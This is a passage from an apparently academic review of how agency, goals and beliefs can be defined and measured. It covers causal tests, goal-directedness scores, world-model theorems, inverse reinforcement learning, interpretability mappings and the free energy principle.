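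Even with this result, the animal might only be repeating actions that have led to food in the past, and so have formed a habit of walking away from the smell. To test this, the experimenter could move the box while the animal watches and see where the animal goes on the next trial, before a new habit could form.

### Changing what actions do

All these tests alter the consequences of the animal's choices and check whether the choices change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

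They argue that their definition avoids two weaknesses in Orseau and colleagues' method. When a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to compress. A method that considers only what a system actually does may also mistake the rock for an agent.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

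$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice changes so that p = 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It might find out through repeated trials.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same on both sides, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that identifies decision and goal variables from the results of such experiments.

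By this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would keep switching on the device in a cold room even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same goes for most AI systems trained by reward once their training has stopped. A smell-following reflex would not be an agent either, although natural selection might have produced a different one if food had smelled different.

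The definition depends on the system being able to find out about the change. A person who has not heard that the pipes have frozen will also keep turning the tap. Kenton and colleagues address this by exposing the system to the altered world many times and recording its behavior once that has stabilized. But someone still has to decide how much time to allow and what counts as part of the system. These choices can change the result, because a species of moth would meet the definition over enough generations even though a single moth would not.

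Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best choice in every situation the experimenter sets up, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The proof therefore covers only ideal agents, and doesn't guarantee that everything that passes the test in practice has goals. The algorithm also treats a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. Its results depend on which variables the experimenter includes, so they are relative to a frame.

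### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction and defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To compute it, a researcher first proposes a goal, in the form of a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. The goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a system might pursue it well or badly. For each average level of success that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. These policies form a set Π_U. The score is the amount by which the best of them outperforms random guessing at predicting the system's actual policy π:

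$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D\mid\mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here D stands for each decision, Pa_D for the variables that directly influence it, |dom(D)| for the number of options, and 𝔼_π for an average over what the system actually does.

A mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 on average and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. An animal that found food in the four-armed maze 90% of the time would score about 0.95 per trial, out of a maximum of 1.39. The smell-following reflex would also score about 0.95 as long as the smell and the food stayed together, because MEG compares goal-seeking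 with random behaviour and not with other mechanisms.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. Random behaviour scores zero, as does a system that cannot affect the outcomes the goal is about. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score as high as one that always reached it. This makes sense if the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the score for avoidance a negative sign.

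They ran two experiments in a small simulated world, where a system has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. In the first, they made the system's moves more random, and its score fell toward zero. In the second, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and used the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for whatever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares and its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had.

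The choice of outcomes can also make the score meaningless. Anything that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly goal-directed toward doing what it does, so the goal has to concern something other than the system's actions. A low score is inconclusive because the researcher may not have measured the outcome the system was pursuing. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might eventually avoid some of these problems.

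### From behaviour to a model of the world

So far, the evidence that a system has beliefs and goals has been that it acts as if it has them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one class of agents, behaviour also determines an approximate model of the environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities do not change over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, follows a deterministic policy, and takes its goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times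 the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy is enough to calculate an estimate P̂ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot on the mouse's icy floor will attempt any goal we set. We ask it to try moving right 10 times and either succeed at least 8 times or succeed at most 7 times, with a different first action for each option. If each attempt works with probability 0.75, the chance of at least 8 successes is about 0.53, so an ideal robot picks that option. If we raise the threshold to 9, the chance falls to 0.24 and it picks the other. From the switch between 8 and 9, we can estimate the probability at about 0.8. With 100 attempts, the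 switch comes between 75 and 76, which gives a much closer estimate.

For this probability and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 1,001 is 0.06. But for an event that happens once in a thousand times, the bound at depth 1,001 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may know nothing about the event.

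Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy gives no useful bound on the probabilities. The theorem therefore does not apply to a thermostat, which just reacts to the present temperature. Richens and colleagues report that their methods can still recover accurate models from agents that fall well short of the assumed competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to the conditions in its title.

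This goes somewhat beyond an "as if" description. If a system can pursue many long-range goals, its dispositions must include information about how its world works, regardless of who is watching or how its makers built it. But "contain" is a strong word for what the theorem establishes. A printed table of the robot's answers to the either-or questions would also let us calculate how slippery the ice is, though nothing in the table uses that figure to plan. Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, which leaves open whether the system has a separate part that represents the world and helps produce its actions.

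A real system probably couldn't rely on a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than 10¹² simple goals and more than 10¹²⁰ sequences of ten such goals. Building a model and planning with it is much more compact. This is a good reason to expect a general agent to contain a working model, but it depends on limits on memory and training, which are not part of the theorem.

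The result fits Dennett's view better than Fodor's. It recovers something like beliefs from what an agent would do across a range of situations, which is where Dennett locates them, and it does not require sentences in the head. It is less helpful with desires, because the method infers an agent's model from its policy and a goal that is already known. Richens and colleagues contrast this with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model, and with inverse planning, which infers the goal from the policy and the model. An observer watching an animal in a maze would have to infer both what it wants and what it believes from its behaviour alone.

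## Whether being an agent depends on who describes the system

Every test of agency so far has relied on choices that someone made beforehand. Kenton and colleagues' results depend on which variables the experimenter includes, and Orseau and colleagues' on which goals the observer considers. Abel and colleagues argue that no test can avoid such choices, so whether a system is an agent is always relative to them. They call the full set of choices a frame, which consists of a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables for working out where its actions come from, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

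### Four choices

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be an object in the surroundings or belong with the person as a tool for acting and observing. Abel and colleagues add the case of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. We could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. That choice can change some important quantities, including which policy is best.

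Agency can depend on where the boundary is drawn and still be objective, because the person and the person with the stick are two different systems, and what is true of one may be false of the other. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other conditions, and they do not base their argument on it.

A bird seems clearly to be the source of its flapping, and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball seems clearly not to be the source of its fall, since it contributes nothing to it. A test for this needs a causal model, and models with different variables can give different answers. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a model of a thermostat alone contains no agent, but a model that includes its designers does.

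Whether a system has a goal is even harder to settle. A broken thermostat stuck on a setting of 20 degrees behaves just as it would if its goal were to set the temperature to 20. A rock's behaviour fits the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. These are not meaningful goals, but Abel and colleagues argue that we need some outside principle to exclude them.

Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on the standard used. Suppose it follows a fixed policy of turning the heat on below 20 degrees and off above. It adapts if adapting means changing its output when the temperature changes, but not if adapting means changing how it responds to the same temperature.

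Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. They limit their claims to "nearly all" or "many" systems, and a system can meet one condition in one frame and fail it in another without being an agent in either. Someone hunting for lost keys seems to have a goal in any plausible frame. The disagreement about adaptation looks partly about words, since both sides could agree about everything the thermostat would do. The claim about goals is the most serious of the four because mathematical results support it.

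### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe a system's actions and try to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is always the function that is zero everywhere, because it makes no action better than any other and so makes every policy optimal. If an animal in a maze goes straight to the food, its behaviour is optimal whether it wants food or wants nothing.

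One reply is that the zero function fits any behaviour, so it gives no reason to expect the animal at the food rather than in an empty arm. Researchers therefore add a principle for choosing among the functions that fit. Ng and Russell proposed choosing one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin. This rules out the zero function, which scores all behaviour equally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the various algorithms as different principles for making this choice.

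More evidence also helps observers work out an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, but that several experiments can reduce other uncertainty about the agent's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observers can recover an agent's rewards by watching it in sufficiently different environments, if its choices are random in a particular way.

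These methods assume that the observer knows roughly how well the agent pursues its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce the same policy.

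Suppose a man eats chocolate every evening. He may like it and be good at getting what he likes. But his behaviour also fits three strange descriptions:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- He wants, at each moment, exactly what he is about to do, and his planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he is about to do, and his planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

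It is natural to reject these as contrived and look for the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work. Let K be the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. From any pair (p, R) that fits the man's behaviour, a short extra program can compute his policy, by applying p to R, and then build any of the three strange pairs from that policy. If c is the most that such a step can add, then

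$$K(\text{strange pair})\le K(p,R)+c$$

This is true of every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the strange pairs are never much more complex than the simplest. Now let −p be the planner that reverses whatever rewards it receives and then acts as p would. The two reversals cancel out, so (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and

$$K(-p,-R)\le K(p,R)+c$$

Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a man who loves chocolate from one who hates it but is extremely bad at avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues' score also does not distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it.

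The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible description of the man is a single symbol. The proof covers languages in which steps like reversing a reward are short, as in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the strange ones. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper's planner would have to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

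People nevertheless often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Their conclusion supports Abel and colleagues as long as behaviour is the only evidence. But the man who loves chocolate and the man who hates it presumably have different brains. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that we should look at mechanisms because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside.

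### Whether a rock can run a program

Looking inside a system helps only if we can tell which algorithm it is running, and that requires a mapping from its physical states to the algorithm's states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that such mappings are far too easy to find. He claimed that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next).

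Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction. Take a machine that alternates between states A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always receiving slightly different radiation and gravitational pulls from its surroundings. Call the set of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now define

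$$a=s_1\lor s_3\lor s_5\lor s_7,\qquad b=s_2\lor s_4\lor s_6$$

where ∨ means "or". If a stands for A and b for B, the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the machine would. The same trick works for any other sequence. If running the right program were enough to have beliefs and goals, the rock would have them too.

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the machine. An implementation must also get right what would have happened in other circumstances, because those possible runs are part of what defines the machine. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. And if the machine has further states C and D, with a rule that C leads to D, the mapping does not even specify which states of the rock count as C. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that a and b are unnatural groupings, because he doubts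 that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

Chalmers then shows that a slightly more elaborate rock could pass this test. Suppose it contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it. With the dial in its first position, the clock's states can stand for one run of the machine. Other dial positions can stand for runs that start from states the first run never reached. Every transition is then reliable, including those that never happen, so the rock implements every automaton that takes no input.

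This second result is less worrying for agency than it may look, because an agent has to respond to its surroundings, and a rock with a clock and a dial will not turn on a boiler when the room gets cold. Chalmers's own solution is to require more internal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain that his preferred automata have states made up of several components. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do.

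Geiger and colleagues make the requirement more precise using interventions, which are changes that someone makes to a system from outside. Let L be the physical system, H the algorithm, and τ the mapping from states of L to states of H. Let i be an intervention on L and ω(i) the matching intervention on H. Then L implements H if, for all the interventions considered,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

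If we change the system, let it run and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, we must get the same answer as if we had made the matching change in the algorithm and run that. This test is hard for a rock to pass, but how hard it is in general depends on which mappings we allow.

### Any network, any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that the old problem returns if any mapping is allowed. They study artificial neural networks, in which researchers can record and change everything inside.

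One task takes four inputs and asks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those answers agree. An obvious algorithm works out the first two answers separately and then compares them. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers find the part of the network that seems to store the first answer and replace its contents with those from a run on another input. They then check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The proportion of swaps for which it matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

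Information is often spread over many artificial neurons, so researchers first recode the network's activity, make the swap in the new code, and then convert the result back. The recoding has to be reversible. Most researchers also require it to be linear, like a rotation of the axes on a graph. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible recoding and prove that any algorithm then maps perfectly onto any network, under five assumptions:

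1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. Every layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from some pattern of activity.
4. The network has enough neurons in a suitable order to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The swaps can use only values that some input could produce. Roughly, the second assumption lets the recoding sort patterns of activity by the algorithm's variables, and the third lets it convert each swapped pattern into one that gives the required output.

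Simpler recodings were less successful in the experiments. In a network trained on the equality task, accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with a linear recoding, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a flexible non-linear one. The flexible recoding also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random settings. But accuracy for an algorithm that first copies the first input stayed at about 50% with every recoding, which is no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their recoding was not powerful enough in this case, so a mapping that exists in theory may be hard to find.

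The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. The model reads a sentence in which two people find something and one of them gives it to someone, and it has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the flexible recoding reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, including sizes that never learn the task. These models do not even meet the fifth assumption.

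Most likely, the recoding itself had learned to do the task. When Sutter and colleagues found the recoding with one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. We learn little about how the model works from a mapping that is accurate only for the names used to find it. Geiger and colleagues likewise recommend judging mappings by how well they generalise and predict.

Requiring a linear recoding helps but does not guarantee success. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear recodings can also link causally unrelated features of a network in a way that resembles the variable researchers are looking for. A stricter requirement may exclude variables that the network does store in a complicated form.

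### What makes one description better than another

Dennett's test for real patterns fairly easily rules out describing the rock as a machine that alternates between A and B. To describe it that way, someone has to list the rock's physical states minute by minute, and can do so only after the rock has been through them, so the description is no shorter than the list and predicts nothing. The test helps less with the man and the chocolate, because Armstrong and Mindermann's strange descriptions are short and predict the man's behaviour perfectly. Simplicity and prediction can therefore give good reasons to deny that a rock is an agent while leaving open what a man wants.

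Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's view could provide a principle for choosing frames, which is to use the one that best predicts or explains. List, unlike Dennett, holds that successfully explaining something as an agent is only evidence that it is one. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is a sign that someone can drive but does not make them able to. Some people can also drive without a licence.

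In his view, the sign is strongest when we cannot explain what a system does without treating it as an agent. Political scientists, for example, explain votes by what voters want and believe. Otherwise they would have to explain elections the way physicists explain the diffusion of heat, and nobody knows how to do that.

But "cannot" may depend on who is explaining. Dennett's Martians could predict every movement of every voter from physics. List could reply, as Dennett does, that they would still miss a real pattern. List also needs to explain what his sign indicates. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a target state or rankings of such states. To find these in a system, we need a mapping from its physical states to what they represent, which again raises the question of which mappings to allow. There may well be a fact about whether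 a system has such representations, but List's sign does not give us a way to find them.

### Relative and arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it belongs to the observer's perspective and is not an objective feature of the system. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Systems in the first class only react, those in the second have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and those in the third change their own rules as a result of what they have done. They argue that only systems in the third class can be agents.

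It is doubtful that this avoids frames. Suppose a system receives input x and produces output y, and that w is a set of internal settings that change with experience:

$$y_t=f(w_t,x_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=g(w_t,x_t)$$

The system is in the third class if w counts as part of its rules, because the rules then change, and in the second if w counts as part of its memory, because f and g are then fixed rules. The same choice determined whether a fixed policy seemed adaptive. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch fully on or fully off, in the second. A bang-bang thermostat may need a memory if it switches on and off at different temperatures, but otherwise these are two names for the same device.

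A property can depend on a frame and still be objective, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. Velocity is an example. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is her real velocity, but once we choose a frame, the answer is a matter of fact that anyone can measure, correctly or incorrectly. An exact rule also converts one figure to the other, and some facts are the same in both frames, such as how fast she is approaching the passenger in front of her.

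Some facts about agency stay the same across frames. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat runs the boiler for longer, and one stuck on a single setting does not. This is true whether or not we call either of them an agent. But Abel and colleagues do not give a rule for converting between frames, or a general account of what stays the same. Without these, "relative to a frame" could mean little more than "depending on what we mean by agent".

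The comparison with motion also fails in a way that supports the objectivity of agency. The train and the ground are equally good frames for describing motion, as long as the train moves steadily. But describing a rock as trying to convince us that it is a rock is worse than describing it in the ordinary way, because it adds a goal without improving any prediction. The argument Abel and colleagues give shows that we have to choose a frame, but not that the choice is arbitrary, as they claim. Predictive success will not always single out one frame, though. Drawing the agent's boundary round the person may give better predictions for one purpose, and drawing it round the person with the stick may do so for another.

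## Defining agents at every scale by Markov blankets and free energy

Supporters of the free energy principle hope to take at least one of these choices away from the observer by letting physics determine where an agent ends. Friston first proposed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that lasts long enough to count as a thing. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, whereas many theories in biology ask what things must do in order to exist. They answer that anything with the right kind of boundary behaves as if it were inferring what lies beyond it.

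### From a steady state to free energy

Let x be the state of a system together with its surroundings. The argument starts from an equation for how x changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+\omega$$

Here f(x), the flow, is the average direction of change from x, and ω is random noise. Friston and colleagues assume that the system has a steady state, meaning that the variables keep changing but the probability p(x) of finding them at any particular values does not. Living things stay in such a state only by taking in energy, so researchers call it a nonequilibrium steady state. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) treats the steady state as an axiom, so the principle doesn't explain how organisms come to have one.

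Let h(x) = −ln p(x). This quantity, the surprisal, is large for improbable states. In a steady state, the flow splits into three parts:

$$f(x)=Q\,\nabla h(x)-\Gamma\,\nabla h(x)-\Lambda(x)$$

The gradient ∇h points toward less probable states, and Γ reflects the strength of the noise, so the middle term moves the system toward more probable states. The first term moves it among equally probable states, and Λ is a correction. The probable states are simply the ones to which the flow keeps returning the system, although this movement may sound like pursuing a goal.

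The next step is to sort the variables into four groups. The table shows which variables directly affect each group and how Friston and colleagues apply the scheme to a cell.

| Group | Directly affected by | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External, η | η, s, a | The surroundings |
| Sensory, s | η, s, a | The surface of the membrane |
| Active, a | s, a, μ | Protein filaments under the membrane |
| Internal, μ | s, a, μ | The rest of the interior |

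The sensory and active variables together form the Markov blanket, b. Internal and external variables affect each other only through it. In an example from *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), the position of an object is external, the pattern of light on the retina belongs to the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is internal.

Blankets must also meet a statistical condition:

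$$p(\eta,\mu\mid b)=p(\eta\mid b)\,p(\mu\mid b)$$

An observer may learn a lot about the outside by looking inside, because both sides vary with the blanket, but learns nothing more about it this way if they already know the blanket's state.

Because of this correlation, internal states can be described as encoding "beliefs" about external states. As Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) explain in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, each blanket state has an expected internal state, μ, and a probability distribution over external states, η. Pairing the two gives a map from internal states to distributions over external ones. The distribution paired with μ, written q_μ(η), is the belief that μ encodes. For the map to work, each sensory state needs its own internal state. Friston and colleagues therefore limit the straightforward use of the principle to large things,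 with more internal variables and more active variables than sensory ones.

The variational free energy of the thing is

$$F(b,\mu)=-\ln p(b,\mu)+D_{KL}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid b)\big]$$

The first term is the surprisal of the thing's own state. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the actual distribution of external states, and is zero if they match. F is called a free energy because its form is similar to that of a quantity in statistical mechanics, but it is not an energy in the physicist's sense.

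Friston and colleagues conclude that internal and active variables tend to change in ways that reduce F, apart from circulation of the kind described above. Such a change looks like perception when it occurs in internal variables, and like action when it occurs in active variables, because active variables change what reaches the senses. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, give the example of an organism that is too warm, which can update its internal state to register that it is hot or move into the shade. Perception and action described this way are together called active inference.

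### Beliefs in a stone

Suppose the inside, the outside and the blanket each have one variable, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. When the blanket has the value b, the external variable averages 0.8b and the internal one averages 0.5b, so the external average is always 1.6 times the internal average. The belief that goes with internal state μ is a normal distribution with mean 1.6μ and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The internal and external variables have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 when the blanket's value is unknown, but no correlation for any fixed b.

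If b = 1 and the internal state is at its average of 0.5, the belief has a mean of 0.8, which is correct. If the internal state drifts to 0.7, the mean of the belief rises to 1.12. The free energy then goes up by

$$\frac{(1.12-0.8)^2}{2\times0.36}+\frac{(0.7-0.5)^2}{2\times0.75}\approx0.14+0.03=0.17$$

where 0.75 is the variance of the internal state for a given b. A tendency to return to 0.5 therefore reduces free energy and corrects the belief at the same time.

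This arithmetic also applies to nonliving things. Suppose the surface of a stone is b degrees above its usual temperature. Sunshine also heats the surface, so the air may be only 0.8b above its own usual temperature, and the stone's core may be 0.5b above. The core then "represents" the air, because multiplying the core's deviation by 1.6 gives the air's. Some defenders accept this. In the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), a reader who takes active inference seriously says that, by the principle, even rocks "learn" about the temperature around them.

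But no part of the stone multiplies anything by 1.6. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) object that this account treats even simple feedback systems as making inferences from a model of the world, although the observer supplies the model. They contrast such systems with the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to a rise in temperature by turning down genes for respiration before oxygen runs out. If warmth stops being a sign that oxygen will run out, the bacteria can evolve to weaken this response. The correlation between the bacterium's internal state and its environment helps regulate the organism, which is closer to what theories of semantic information require.

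The word "belief" is loose in another way. The best estimate of the external state from the internal state alone is 0.4μ, a quarter of the 1.6μ that the belief implies. The estimates differ because the factor of 1.6 relates only the average internal and external states for a given b, and the internal state is often away from its average. They agree if the internal state follows the blanket exactly.

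### Quantum systems and the symmetry between agent and environment

Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, restate the principle without assuming a background of space and time, or any randomness that is independent of an observer. They divide an isolated quantum system into two parts, A and B. If the parts are entangled, neither has a definite state of its own. If they are separable, each does. The entanglement entropy measures the difference:

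$$S=-\sum_i|\alpha_i|^2\log_2|\alpha_i|^2$$

Here |α_i|² is the weight of each matched pair of states in the joint state. If one pair has all the weight, S is zero and the parts are separable. If two pairs share the weight equally, S is 1 bit.

Separability takes the place of the blanket condition. As long as A and B are separable, their interaction amounts to an exchange of answers to yes-or-no questions. Fields and colleagues picture a row of bits between them, called a holographic screen. A writes on the screen and B reads it, then B writes and A reads. The screen carries everything either can find out about the other. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) defines free energy in this setting as the difference between the string of bits a system has just written and the string it reads next. Fields and colleagues use a related measure, the error in a system's predictions of the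 bits it observes. Their version applies in principle at any scale, including to quantum fields and black holes.

It also makes the relationship between a system and its environment exactly symmetrical. Every bit that A writes is a bit that B reads, so if A is an agent acting on B, B is also an agent acting on A. The classical version has a similar symmetry. Friston and colleagues point out that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external", and "active" and "sensory", and describe the outside as tracking the inside. In the example above, the internal average is 0.625 times the external one, so the air "represents" the core of the stone just as the core represents the air. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, looked for an asymmetry between agent and environment.

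Fields and colleagues reintroduce a distinction by separating trivial agents from nontrivial ones. A trivial agent treats all the bits on the screen alike. A nontrivial agent observes some, uses others as a memory, and takes in energy and gets rid of heat through the rest. Storing records takes energy, so this division makes memory possible. A nontrivial agent is much closer to the ordinary idea of an agent. But the division is internal to A, and they show that B cannot detect it, because the same interaction at the screen is compatible with many internal arrangements. Strictly applied, their definition makes agency a fact about the system that no test of its outward behaviour could establish.

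In the quantum version of the free energy principle, A would have to copy B's quantum state to predict B perfectly, and quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state exactly. If the prediction errors nevertheless go to zero, A and B are no longer separable but entangled, like an atom and a photon it has absorbed. Fields and colleagues find that in this limit the principle is equivalent to unitarity, the rule that an isolated quantum system conserves information. They see this as evidence that the principle is fundamental. It also means that obeying the principle cannot distinguish agents from anything else, since every isolated quantum system obeys unitarity.

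### One definition and many degrees

Defenders can accept this result because they do not expect the basic definition to distinguish people from stones. *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a definition covering almost everything lets researchers stop debating which things are agents and instead measure how much of an agent each thing is, for example by its competence or the flexibility of its preferences. The essay counts graphics chips and successive generations of chatbots as agents, and maintains that they are more interesting agents than rocks.

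A single definition is useful because researchers can describe cells and animals with the same mathematics and do not have to decide in advance where cognition begins.

Degrees of agency are difficult to measure. Free energy alone is a poor measure because, as the essay notes, two systems in thermal equilibrium already minimise it without processing any information from each other. The essay therefore follows Levin, known for his experiments on cells and tissues, in choosing whichever level of agency allows the most efficient prediction and control. This is very close to Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance. The physical definition counts nearly everything as an agent, but how much agency each thing has again depends on the observer's choices.

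### Blankets in a model and blankets in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical modelling. In a network of variables, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that Friston and his followers treat this tool as if it identified real boundaries such as skins and membranes. Suppose low air pressure brings rain, and rain makes people buy umbrellas. Once someone knows how much it rained, also knowing the air pressure may not help them predict umbrella sales. Rain is then a Markov blanket between the two, but nobody thinks it is the physical boundary of an object.

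Friston and colleagues could reply that they start from physical influences, not just statistics. Whether the inside of a cell can affect its surroundings without going through the membrane is an empirical question. But someone still has to choose the variables. In the scheme for a whole cell, the active variables are protein filaments. In a model of electrical signalling that Beni and Friston describe, the internal variables are ion channels, the sensory variable is an electric current injected by an experimenter, and the active variable is the voltage across the membrane. Both models may be useful, but they put the blanket in different places.

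Beni and Friston largely concede the point. They warn against treating features of these models as literal descriptions, and say the models' idealisations prevent direct conclusions about the nature and extent of agency. They add that scientists can still learn from a model that is not literally true. This is a reasonable defence of blankets as a method, but it gives up the hope that physics alone would determine the boundary. The choice of variables is also part of what Abel and colleagues call a frame.

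### How many systems qualify

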